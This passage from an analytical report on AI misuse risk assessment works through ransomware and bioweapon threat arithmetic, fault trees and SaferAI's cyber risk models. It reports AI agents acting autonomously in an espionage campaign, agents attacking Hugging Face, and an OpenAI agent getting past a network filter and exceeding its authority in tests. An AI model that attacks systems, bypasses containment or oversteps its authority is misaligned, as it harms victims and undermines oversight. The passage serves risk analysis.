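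The results depend on the power law and on who is willing to act. The law could hold for everyone with the relevant skills but not for those who would attack. If deterrence leaves only five of the 100 state-level teams willing, those five would achieve 3.5 successes at seven steps, and scientists would become the main danger even though the attack is no easier. Scientists would also become the main danger if there were many more of them than the power law predicts. With 100,000 scientists instead of 10,000, they would achieve about 164 successes at seven steps, more than twice as many as the states. Without knowing the shape of the distribution, an analyst can't tell from the number of steps whether to watch hobbyists, scientists or governments.

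Treating the steps as independent probably underestimates weak groups' chances of success. Righetti points out that anyone who succeeds at the laboratory work is likely to be unusually able or persistent, and so has a better chance at the remaining steps than the rest of the group.

Steps also differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest step then does most to limit who can succeed. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the hardest step is finding out whether a new organism will actually spread in the world, which he estimates is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. He thinks that only well-resourced actors who mean to do harm could create a new organism with catastrophic effects, and that governments should therefore look for large secret research programmes rather than try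 to control access for everyone who works in biology.

According to Montague, Sandberg and Nelson say that weak actors make up most of the danger, but they found this only for attacks with few steps. Montague's own argument is theoretical and concerns new organisms. He thinks the world would probably contain an outbreak of a known disease such as smallpox, because doctors would recognise it and vaccines exist. Righetti's estimate covers known viruses and a much lower death toll. Both could be right, because a lone attacker may be able to kill 10,000 people but not to threaten civilisation.

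### Crime for profit

The rarity argument hardly applies to extortion, because many people want money and a criminal can extort it without wanting anyone dead. A group that fails against one company can try the next, and each success funds further attempts. The police may be unable to arrest a group in another country. The manufacturer's safest course is to assume that the incentive condition already holds and to focus on the server and the backups.

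AI can increase the number of these attempts by making each one cheaper. At $2,000 an attack, a group with a 5 per cent chance of success and the same expected loss from arrest would need a ransom of at least $140,000 to break even. If a model cuts the cost to $200, the group breaks even at $104,000 and can profitably attack somewhat smaller companies. Almost all of that $104,000 is due to the risk of arrest, so better policing would discourage this group more than making its tools expensive again.

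### What Anthropic has observed

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that an actor it calls GTG-1002 had used its Claude model for espionage. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the actor compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. All three authors work at Anthropic.

GTG-1002 ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on a computer set up for security testing and connected it to freely available hacking tools. The agent searched for targets, exploited weaknesses, moved between machines and copied data. It ran commands itself and decided during the attack what to do next and which data to take. All four conditions held for these victims, and the actor wanted the information enough to build the software that linked the stages of the attack. But the account doesn't establish how much of this the actor could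 have done without AI, so it doesn't measure uplift.

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published a broader analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard list of the tactics and techniques that attackers use. The resulting 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics on the list and 482 narrower techniques.

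| What the actors used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack tools, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening the victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines in a network | 6.5% |

Most actors used Claude to prepare attacks, and far fewer used it to move between machines in a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used it this way averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's risk scale, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The scale runs from 0 to 100 and combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. One actor, GTG-1002, scored 100, although it used only 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk actors. Guru and colleagues attribute its score to the way it linked those techniques into an operation that ran mostly without human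 involvement.

An actor's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (*r* = 0.28). An analyst who watched only the most skilled actors would therefore miss many of those the model helped most.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this increase. They also write that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing, but their sample can't show that because it contains only accounts that Anthropic caught, banned and had enough information about to match to the list.

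The sample is biased in other ways too. A provider sees only its own users, so the sample omits criminals who use open models or a competitor's product. It also omits those who used Claude without being noticed, who may be the most careful. Some actors in the sample may have used other AI tools once inside a network, which would make AI seem less common at that stage than it is. One person can also open several accounts.

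Still, hundreds of malicious accounts at one company, Anthropic, in one year are strong evidence that the incentive exists. The count doesn't show how often people attempt attacks, because Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks each actor launched or how many would-be attackers never opened an account.

### Could an assessment ignore intent?

Assessing capability alone may seem safer because intent is so hard to observe. Developers' capability thresholds mostly work this way. A company with millions of customers can't establish what each one wants, but it can test what its model does. Capability also tends to last, while intentions can change quickly. This difference matters most for models with published weights, because the developer would have to predict the intentions of everyone who might ever download them.

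Anthropic's risk scale partly reflects this view. The usual formula for risk multiplies its factors, but Guru and colleagues add their three components. They give the example of an inexperienced user who, while experimenting with an agent, accidentally produces working attack code that can spread by itself. The user has no harmful intent, but the code could still help an attacker, and Anthropic wants to know that its model produced it. Multiplying by zero for intent would remove the case from the results. The drawback of adding is that the score shows only how much attention the case deserves and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

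Ignoring intent entirely produces many false alarms. Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could already engineer and release a dangerous virus. An assessment based on capability alone would count all of them as threats, yet his figures imply only about one attack per 12 million person-years among people with this ability. Nearly all of them are researchers or others who wish no one harm, and a government would need many of them during an epidemic. If AI raised their number to 981,000, monitoring them all would be even harder.

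A developer that blocked every request a cyberattacker might make would also block the security staff who protect the manufacturer. Anthropic sends some of these requests through a verification programme so that defenders can keep using its models. An employer and a plausible task are evidence of a person's purpose, but they can be faked, so the programme reduces false alarms but lets some attackers through.

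Capability alone is also a poor guide to priorities. A model may be as good at helping with biological attacks as with extortion, but people might attempt extortion thousands of times a year and a biological attack once in several decades. An analyst needs to estimate both the number of attempts and the harm from each attempt to decide which threat needs stronger safeguards.

Uncertainty about intent doesn't always affect whether a safeguard is worth adopting. Righetti's central estimate is that the AI system in his scenario would bring expected deaths to 14,000 a year, and his 90 per cent range starts at 1,200. He values 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, so a safeguard that prevented half the deaths would be worth about $58 billion a year at the central estimate and $5 billion at the low end. A government could adopt it at a cost of $1 billion a year without settling how many people want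 to start an epidemic. If it cost $50 billion a year, the decision would depend heavily on the rate of attempts, and it would be worth paying for better evidence about who would try.

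## Combining the four conditions: checklist, product or several pathways

An analyst who has examined all four conditions for the manufacturer might find that the model can break into networks like the manufacturer's, that the criminal group has an account, that the developer's filters stop most of the group's requests, and that the group wants money. To decide whether the risk is active and how serious it is, the analyst needs a rule for combining these findings. There are three obvious candidates:

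- Checklist: the risk is active only if all four conditions hold.
- Product: the analyst puts a number on each factor and multiplies them, so a strong factor can offset a weak one.
- Several pathways: the risk is active if any one pathway to the harm is complete.

### What a checklist misses

A checklist is quick to use and shows which missing condition keeps a risk latent. It works well when a condition is clearly absent, such as when a model runs only on a closed machine.

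A checklist works less well when a condition is only partly met. Filters that stop 90 per cent of criminal requests are a partial barrier, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off. Suppose barriers count as gone once more than half of all misuse gets through. The analyst would then call the risk latent for a model that is open to everyone and whose filters let through 40 per cent of misuse, but active for an unfiltered model that only one small gang can use, even though the first model might do far more harm.

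Checking capabilities one at a time can also miss the dangers of combining them. Murray and colleagues point out that a capability may be of little concern alone but dangerous in combination with another capability or affordance. For example, a gang without a programmer would get limited use from a model that only finds weak points, or from one that writes exploits but has to be told where the weak point is, whereas a system that does both can break in.

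The checklist's third weakness is that an analyst can easily apply it to a single route and overlook the others.

### An attack with two ways in

Safety engineers use *fault trees* to keep track of alternative routes. They start with the event they want to prevent and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. According to Jackson and colleagues, the method comes from the nuclear industry, and a 1975 American study of reactor safety was the first to apply it on a large scale.

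The branches of a fault tree meet at *gates*. An event above an AND gate happens only if every event below the gate happens, while an event above an OR gate happens if at least one event below it does.

Suppose the gang can enter the manufacturer's network either through the old server or by *phishing*, which here means tricking an employee into giving up a password. Either route is enough, so an OR gate joins them. Once inside, the gang must reach the machines that hold the orders and the payroll, then encrypt the files before anyone intervenes. The attack requires entry and both of these steps, so an AND gate joins all three.

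If the two ways in are independent and the gang can try both, its chance of getting in is

*p*(entry) = 1 − (1 − *p*(server)) × (1 − *p*(phishing))

If the gang has a 20 per cent chance of getting in through the server and a 10 per cent chance through phishing, it gets in 28 per cent of the time. At an AND gate the probabilities multiply, provided each is the chance of success once the earlier steps have succeeded. If the gang then has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the right machines and an 80 per cent chance of encrypting the files, the whole attack succeeds 11.2 per cent of the time.

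Updating the server lowers this to 4 per cent. An analyst whose checklist covered only the server would now call the risk latent, although the gang can still get in by phishing.

A *minimal cut set* is a smallest combination of events that is enough to cause the event at the top of the tree. The manufacturer's tree has two:

- the gang enters through the server, reaches the machines and encrypts the files;
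- the gang enters by phishing, reaches the machines and encrypts the files.

The risk is latent only if each of these combinations contains something that can't happen. The manufacturer can block both combinations by preventing a step they share, for instance by dividing its network so that one stolen password doesn't give access to every machine.

An OR gate assumes that the attacker can try every route. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) also uses a CHOICE gate, for attackers who can try only one. A gang that must choose one route and picks the server gets in 20 per cent of the time instead of 28.

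Leaving out alternative routes makes a risk look smaller than it is. Anterola and colleagues give biological attacks as an example. An attacker could order synthetic DNA, take a pathogen from a culture collection or a clinical sample, or isolate one from the environment. If each of these three routes had a 5 per cent chance of working, an attacker who could try them all would have a 14 per cent chance. Screening DNA orders closes only the first route, however well suppliers do it.

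Fault trees also show how the checklist and the several-pathways rule fit together. A fault tree joins each pathway's conditions with an AND gate and joins the pathways with an OR gate, so an analyst can run a separate checklist for each pathway, with different entries. Phishing needs a model that writes convincing emails, and an ordinary chatbot account is enough for that. Breaking in through the server needs a model that can exploit software flaws, and probably tools that let it run commands. A model could therefore meet the capability condition for phishing a year or more before it meets the one for the server.

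Finding one complete pathway shows that the risk is active. If every pathway on an analyst's list is incomplete, the risk may still be active through one the analyst overlooked, such as a login stolen from one of the manufacturer's suppliers.

### Expected harm

To compare a risk with a limit on harm, an analyst needs numbers as well as gates. The usual formula is

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

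Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm for each pathway with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the differences.

The four conditions don't correspond neatly to the three terms, because each condition can affect all of them:

| Condition | Attempts | Probability of success | Harm per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Attacks take less time, so each actor makes more | The system does steps at which the actor would fail | Actors can take on larger targets |
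| Deployment | More actors can use the system | The system can run the tools that an attack needs | A system with wide permissions can do more damage |
| Barriers | Account bans make some actors give up | Updates and alarms stop attacks | Backups shorten the interruption |
| Incentives | More actors find an attack worthwhile | Actors keep trying for longer | Actors pick the victims with most to lose |

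In a product, a high value for one term can make up for a low value for another. Anterola and colleagues divide the world's estimated $500 billion of yearly cybercrime among ten pathways. They assign phishing and account takeover 80 million attempts a year, a 10 per cent success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion. They assign disruption of critical infrastructure 60 attempts a year, the same success rate and $3 billion of harm per success, which comes to $18 billion. A successful attack on infrastructure does 300,000 times as much harm as a successful phishing attack, but the yearly total is less than a quarter as large. Anterola and colleagues chose these values to add up to $500 billion, so they are more useful for illustrating the arithmetic than for describing actual cybercrime.

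If any term is zero, the product is zero, which agrees with the checklist. Otherwise, the analyst needs only one cut-off for the product, instead of one for each condition.

An average doesn't show how harm is distributed. A thousand thefts of $15,000 each per year and a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $1.5 billion disaster both average $15 million a year, but a company that could absorb the thefts might be ruined by the disaster. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer an estimate of how likely harm is to exceed a certain amount.

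### A formula that starts with the capability

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, break down the likelihood of a harmful scenario differently:

*P*(harmful scenario) = *P*(capability exists) × *P*(capability misused | exists) × *P*(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that next year's models will be able to break into well-defended networks. If they can, there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will use one for extortion, and if someone does, a 20 per cent chance that a hospital will have to close. The chance of the whole scenario is then 8 per cent.

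This formula suits capabilities that may not exist yet, because it accounts for uncertainty about whether they will. For a model that has already passed the relevant tests, the first term is close to 1.

The middle term combines most of the other conditions, because whether someone misuses a capability depends on who can use the system, whether its safeguards stop them and whether they have a reason to try. If an analyst lowers the term from 50 to 25 per cent, a reader can't tell which of these has changed. Once millions of people can use a model, the term is also close to 1 whether ten or ten thousand of them misuse it, although the expected harm could differ a thousandfold.

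According to Murray and colleagues, Wisakanto and colleagues place each likelihood in a band instead of giving it an exact value, and rate severity separately on a scale from marginal to globally catastrophic. The bands span orders of magnitude, which is sensible when the evidence is thin, but a band from 1 to 10 per cent is too wide to show that a new filter has halved the risk.

### A worked example

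Suppose 200 criminal groups attack companies like the manufacturer, and each successful attack costs the victim $3 million. Without AI, each group makes five attempts a year and succeeds 2 per cent of the time. With a new model, each could make ten attempts and succeed 6 per cent of the time. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Groups | Attempts per group | Total attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks | Expected harm |
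|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | $60 million |
| With AI | 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 6% | 120 | $360 million |

AI would add $300 million a year if every group could use the model for all its attacks and no safeguard stopped them. Let *u* be the share of this potential use that is both accessible to the groups and unblocked. If a group that can't use the model goes back to its old tools and does no worse than before, then

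added harm = $300 million × *u*

If half the groups have access and 10 per cent of their misuse gets past the safeguards, *u* is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. The model then adds $15 million a year, or five more successful attacks. All four conditions on a checklist could hold here, because the model helps, some groups can use it, some misuse gets past the safeguards and the groups want money. But the checklist would not show that the added harm is a twentieth of what it could be.

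Now suppose a regulator limits the added harm to $100 million a year. The added harm reaches this limit when *u* is 0.33. If half of the groups have access, that happens when the safeguards let through two-thirds of the misuse. If every group has access, it happens when they let through one-third. If only a fifth of the groups have access, *u* can't rise above 0.2, so the added harm stays within the limit even if the safeguards fail completely.

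The limit on *u* also depends on who else might attack. Suppose that 300 more people would attack companies if they had the model but can't do so without it. With ten attempts each and a 6 per cent success rate, they would cause another $540 million of harm, all of it due to AI. The formula becomes

added harm = $840 million × *u*

and the model reaches the limit when *u* is 0.12. If everyone has access, the developer can now let through only 12 per cent of misuse instead of 33 per cent, although neither the model nor the safeguards have changed.

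Newcomers are also the hardest actors to count. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If no amateurs do this today, experts can't estimate the percentage by which AI would increase such attacks, so they have to guess the total number.

The developer might prefer a capability threshold, such as a success rate at which it has to restrict the model. If *n* is the number of potential attackers and *p* is their success rate with AI, the added harm reaches the limit when

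*u* × ($30 million × *n* × *p* − $60 million) = $100 million

The $30 million is ten attempts at $3 million each, and the $60 million is the harm without AI. Solving for *p* gives these thresholds:

| Share of potential use, *u* | Success rate that reaches the limit: 200 existing groups | Success rate that reaches the limit: with 300 newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 7% |
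| 0.5 | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 1.1% |

The same limit on harm can therefore require a capability threshold anywhere between 1 and 34 per cent. With newcomers and a *u* of 0.5, the model reaches the limit at a success rate of 1.7 per cent, below the 2 per cent that existing groups achieve without AI, because it leads to more attackers and more attacks.

None of the four conditions has a fixed threshold. How capable a model has to be before it is too dangerous depends on who can use it, how well the safeguards work and how many people would misuse it. A developer that sets a capability threshold is assuming values for the other three conditions, whether or not it writes them down, and should recalculate the threshold when it opens the model to more people.

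The developer could avoid recalculating by assuming the worst case, a *u* of 1. With only the existing groups, it would then have to restrict a model at a success rate of 2.7 per cent, barely above their rate without AI. This approach is simple and cautious, but it would keep many useful models from the public even when good safeguards would have kept the added harm small.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

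In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, several of them at the AI safety organisation SaferAI, released nine models of cyberattacks, which are probably the most detailed published attempt at such a calculation for AI misuse. The attacks range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and include ransomware against small and large firms and sabotage of small and large infrastructure.

Each model has four factors: the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the probability of success and the damage per success. Murray and colleagues break the probability of success into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK list, which Anthropic also used to classify the accounts it banned. An attack succeeds only if every step does. Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attacks made without AI, using crime data mostly from before attackers widely adopted AI.

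They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). Experts had to estimate the link between solving a puzzle and committing a crime, because it is a matter of judgement.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the models, which covered ransomware attacks on small firms. The model had ten factors, several of them steps in the attack, and the experts estimated each factor at five levels of difficulty. Each expert therefore had to provide 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed their estimates in an online workshop and revised them.

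Doing this nine times would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight models. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five descriptions of a cybersecurity expert and had it produce the estimates. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

To combine the estimates, a computer program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a range of expected yearly losses instead of a single number.

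In seven of the nine models, expected harm was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. In most of the models, expected harm was much higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. That level is no longer entirely hypothetical, since Anterola and colleagues left Cybench out of their own threshold in July 2026 because models already solved about 93 per cent of it.

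Murray and colleagues calculate each factor's share of an increase by comparing the logarithms of the amounts by which AI multiplies the factors. In the worked example above, AI doubles the attempts and triples the success rate, so the attempts account for log 2 / log 6, or 39 per cent of the increase, and the success rate for the other 61 per cent. In SaferAI's models, the number of actors contributed most for some attacks, and the probability of success or the damage contributed most for others. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. A developer that measured only how much AI improves an attacker's chance of success would therefore miss much of the estimated increase.

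#### Why two of the estimates fell

The estimated harm fell for espionage by states and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts attributed this to current AI tools getting in the way of skilled attackers and sometimes misleading them. The fall may also be statistical, because they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI, which can lower the average even when the best guess rises.

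For quantities such as the number of actors, Murray and colleagues calculate the average as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. For example, if the best guess without AI is $2 million of damage per attack, with a range from $1 million to $20 million, the average is $4.8 million. If a simulated expert then raises the best guess to $2.5 million but narrows the range to between $1.5 million and $4 million, the average falls to $2.6 million. The two decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI made those attacks less harmful.

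#### How far to trust the numbers

For ransomware against small firms, Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated experts with human ones. The two groups' probabilities differed on average by no more than 6 per cent. But the simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was at times more than ten times the simulated one. Such gaps grow when estimates are multiplied, so if three factors are each 70 per cent too low, their product is 97 per cent too low.

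The human estimates aren't a reliable benchmark either. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of their estimate without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though they had been told it could also solve all the easier ones. Jackson and colleagues, including Murray, also see circularity in using language models to estimate the dangers of language models.

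Multiplying the probabilities of an attack's steps can also give a very different answer from testing the whole attack. Anterola and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities in SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small firms and got an 8.4 per cent chance of taking over a company's network. They also had a direct measurement of the same quantity, because Claude Mythos Preview had completed six of ten attacks on AISI's simulated network. They used that 60 per cent in their estimate of harm and left the sevenfold gap as an open question.

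Part of the gap probably arises because the simulated network had no defenders and the model started inside it. If Anterola and colleagues had used 8.4 per cent, they would have estimated that AI adds about $2.5 billion, instead of $18 billion, to the yearly harm from ransomware and data theft at large companies.

SaferAI's models also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI (*u* = 1 in the worked example). Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets such access, but they left it out because people could still get around the safeguards of even the most advanced models. They also left out new defences that companies might adopt in response, and both omissions raise the estimates.

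The nine scenarios don't cover all cybercrime, which pushes the total down. An analyst also can't simply add the nine results, because the sum could count some losses twice. For example, one model describes criminals who steal logins and sell them. Most of the harm comes later, when the buyers use the logins for ransomware, which has its own models.

Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact figures to make decisions yet, but think the models can help set priorities. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that two models may give very different estimates of the yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard as the most helpful.

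The attack with two ways in shows why this is possible. Updating the server cuts the gang's chance of success from 11.2 to 4 per cent. Dividing the network cuts it to 5.6 per cent if that halves the gang's chance of reaching the right machines. Updating the server is the better choice whether ten gangs attack or a thousand, and whether an attack costs $1 million or $10 million, because these numbers multiply both results equally.

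But the ranking does depend on how likely each way in is to work. If AI raised the chance of successful phishing from 10 to 40 per cent, the gang would succeed 16 per cent of the time if the manufacturer had updated the server and 10.4 per cent if it had divided the network. The manufacturer should then divide its network first.

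## How a change in one condition changes the others

The manufacturer's managers might ask how likely the risk is to be active next year. Suppose an analyst gives each of the four conditions an 80 per cent chance of holding. If the conditions are independent, so that learning whether one holds gives no information about the others, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 per cent. If they aren't independent, the chance can be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent.

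Imagine 100 equally likely versions of next year, with each of the four conditions failing in 20 of them. If all four fail in the same 20 versions, they all hold in the other 80. If no two ever fail in the same version, all four hold in only 20. With any other overlap, the number of versions where all four hold is between 20 and 80.

For *n* conditions with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the limits are

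max(0, *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ *P*(all hold) ≤ the smallest *p*

| Chance of each of four conditions | All four, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0% | 50% |
| 80% | 41% | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 66% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 96% | 96% | 99% |

Assuming that the conditions are independent causes little error when the analyst is almost sure of every condition, but it can cause a large error otherwise. The 41 per cent estimate is too low if the conditions tend to occur together, and may be too high if one condition makes another less likely.

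Most current risk models assume that their factors are independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, and expect an AI model that is good at writing malware to be good at avoiding detection too. In Irregular's tests, however, GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at breaking in but hardly better at staying unnoticed. Estimating the link between every pair of factors is a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of factors. Five factors form 10 pairs, while the ten in SaferAI's model of ransomware against small firms form 45.

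### Cox's criticism of the product formula

American security agencies multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence to decide which sites to protect against terrorists. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula ignores correlations between its factors, and that intelligent attackers adapt to what they learn. Because the factors are correlated, multiplying their averages can rank the wrong site first.

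Suppose gangs make ten attacks a year on each of two companies. Company A's server is out of date for half the year. Attacks on it always succeed during those months and always fail during the rest. At Company B, 60 per cent of attacks succeed at any time of year. Gangs can scan the internet for old servers, and if they attack A only while its server is out of date, all ten attacks succeed. An analyst who multiplies the number of attacks by each company's average vulnerability over the year expects only five successful attacks on A and six on B, and so protects B first.

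Attackers may also know things that the defender doesn't. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011), an attacker chooses between plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, and plan B, with a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or from both plans to 200,000.

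If the attacker can find out in advance whether Plan B will work, protecting against both plans leads to fewer expected deaths than protecting only against B, even though B looks like the attacker's obvious choice. The attacker uses B 60 per cent of the time and switches to A the other 40 per cent. If the defender has protected only against B, the expected number of deaths is 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000, or 180,000, compared with 144,000 if the defender has protected against both.

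AI reduces the work this kind of research takes. A gang could have a model probe both the manufacturer's server and its staff's email habits before choosing which to exploit.

Brown and Cox were arguing with Ezell and colleagues, who saw no fundamental difference between estimating the probabilities of an attack and of an equipment failure. Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that toy examples don't show that the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take into account what they don't know, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

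The counterexample is logically valid, but it doesn't show how often the formula misleads in practice. The formula is probably less misleading for common crime than for terrorism. Thousands of extortion attempts leave records of how criminals respond to defences, whereas a single terrorist group may do something nobody has seen before.

Cox's alternative is a calculation in two stages. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that works best given that response. The gang in the earlier example had a 5 per cent chance of winning a $300,000 ransom, paid $2,000 per attack and counted the risk of arrest as a $5,000 loss, which left an expected gain of $8,000. Suppose the manufacturer can afford one of two improvements:

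- Better updates halve the gang's chance of success. The expected gain falls to $500, and the gang still attacks.
- Better backups cut the ransom the company would pay to $100,000. The gang now expects to lose $2,000 per attack and stops.

Good backups reduce a company's losses from attacks, and they can also stop the attacks altogether. An analyst who held the number of attacks fixed would miss the second effect. Overall crime won't necessarily fall, though, because the attackers may move on to a company without good backups.

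*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) applies the same two-stage reasoning to attacks on AI systems. In its model, a defender divides a budget between finding flaws before attackers do and repairing the damage afterwards, knowing that attackers will then decide how hard to search. Depending on the costs, the defender may do best to pay for both, only one or neither. Faster repair can be worth paying for even when it doesn't make a break-in less likely, because it leaves the attacker less time to profit.

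### What network models can and can't represent

A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each factor to the factors it directly influences. Each factor has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values that the factors directly influencing it can take.

For example, suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that next year's models will be able to break into the manufacturer's network. Suppose also that the chance that extortion will pay well enough to attract a gang is 90 per cent if the models can break in and 40 per cent if they can't. The incentive condition then has an 80 per cent chance of holding (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4). The chance that both the capability and incentive conditions hold is 72 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if they were independent. If a test later shows that the models can break in, the chance that the incentive condition holds rises from 80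 to 90 per cent.

Jackson and colleagues list several limits. The tables grow quickly. A yes-or-no factor with four yes-or-no influences needs 16 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. Experts have to supply most of these, often with little data. If the numbers describing the links are very uncertain, adding the links may not improve the estimate.

Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops. An attack may lead a company to improve its defences, which changes the next attack, but the network can't have an arrow from attacks to defences and another back again. An analyst can get around this by giving each factor a separate entry for each month, so that January's attack affects February's defences. This multiplies the number of probabilities again. A simpler option is to keep the model static and replace it often, although experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that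 the field has the resources to keep up.

### Links that help a risk become active

A more capable model can create an incentive where there was none. With a 2 per cent chance of success, the gang in the earlier example would expect to lose $1,000 per attack. At 5 per cent it would expect to gain $8,000, and at 10 per cent $23,000. An analyst should record the improvement only once, under capability, but allow for the extra attempts it causes.

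Ransomware grew similarly as attack tools spread, and the rising scores of the accounts that Anthropic banned may partly reflect the same link.

Capability also affects deployment. The more useful a system is, the more its owner gains by giving it important work and the permissions to do it. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to bring AI into uses that are now too complex or costly, including sensitive ones in government and defence. Some of this is already happening. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes AI moving from producing information to supporting decisions and carrying out tasks. It also assessed 24 countries' preparedness for the risks of advanced AI and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting permissions and controlling deployment.

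Competition can weaken barriers. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this promise in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

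The reasoning has some merit. If two developers are equally far along and only one pauses, customers and criminals can soon get a similar model from the other, and the developer that paused loses money and influence. But if every developer reasons this way, none will pause, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did. The change also removes a barrier when competition is closest and developers have the strongest reasons to cut corners. An analyst who had counted the promise as a barrier independent of the market would have overestimated its strength.

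Wide use can also weaken oversight. Suppose an employee at the manufacturer approves 20 of an AI system's emails a day and spends a minute on each. If the system starts writing 2,000 a day, reading them as carefully would take about 33 hours a day, so the company has to hire more people, check a sample or let approval become a formality. Checking a sample may soon seem normal, and a new employee may never learn that the company used to check every email.

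According to the Federation of American Scientists, systems that shorten the time for decisions pose a related danger because they leave people fewer chances to verify information and intervene. There is less evidence for this link than for the others. Stix and colleagues advise companies to weigh the downsides of reduced oversight but don't measure how often it happens.

### Links that hold a risk back

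Harm, or a near miss, can lead developers to restore barriers. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

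In September, another OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Both companies also promised that month to let outside evaluators work inside them, according to the news agency ANI.

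These pauses show that competition doesn't always keep companies from pausing, even after Anthropic had weakened its promise. Both companies had incidents that summer, which may have helped because neither was pausing alone. But the August pauses lasted only weeks, and OpenAI announced its first one about five weeks after the attack. A gang that needs three weeks to break into a factory would have finished by then. The pauses also didn't stop models from improving for long, since by 1 December AISI had tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and found that it could break into a hardened network.

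A forecast should include the chance that an early incident leads to new controls, the delay before they take effect, and the chance that they lapse. If attention fades after a few months, the same pressures that weakened the barriers can weaken them again.

The other main restraint is that defenders can use AI too. The manufacturer's security staff could use the same model as an attacker to find the weak point in the old server and repair it first. The same improvement in capability would then strengthen a barrier. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on defensive AI can also speed up attacks and shift the balance between attackers and defenders in unpredictable ways. It cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

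### How the balance between attack and defence can reverse
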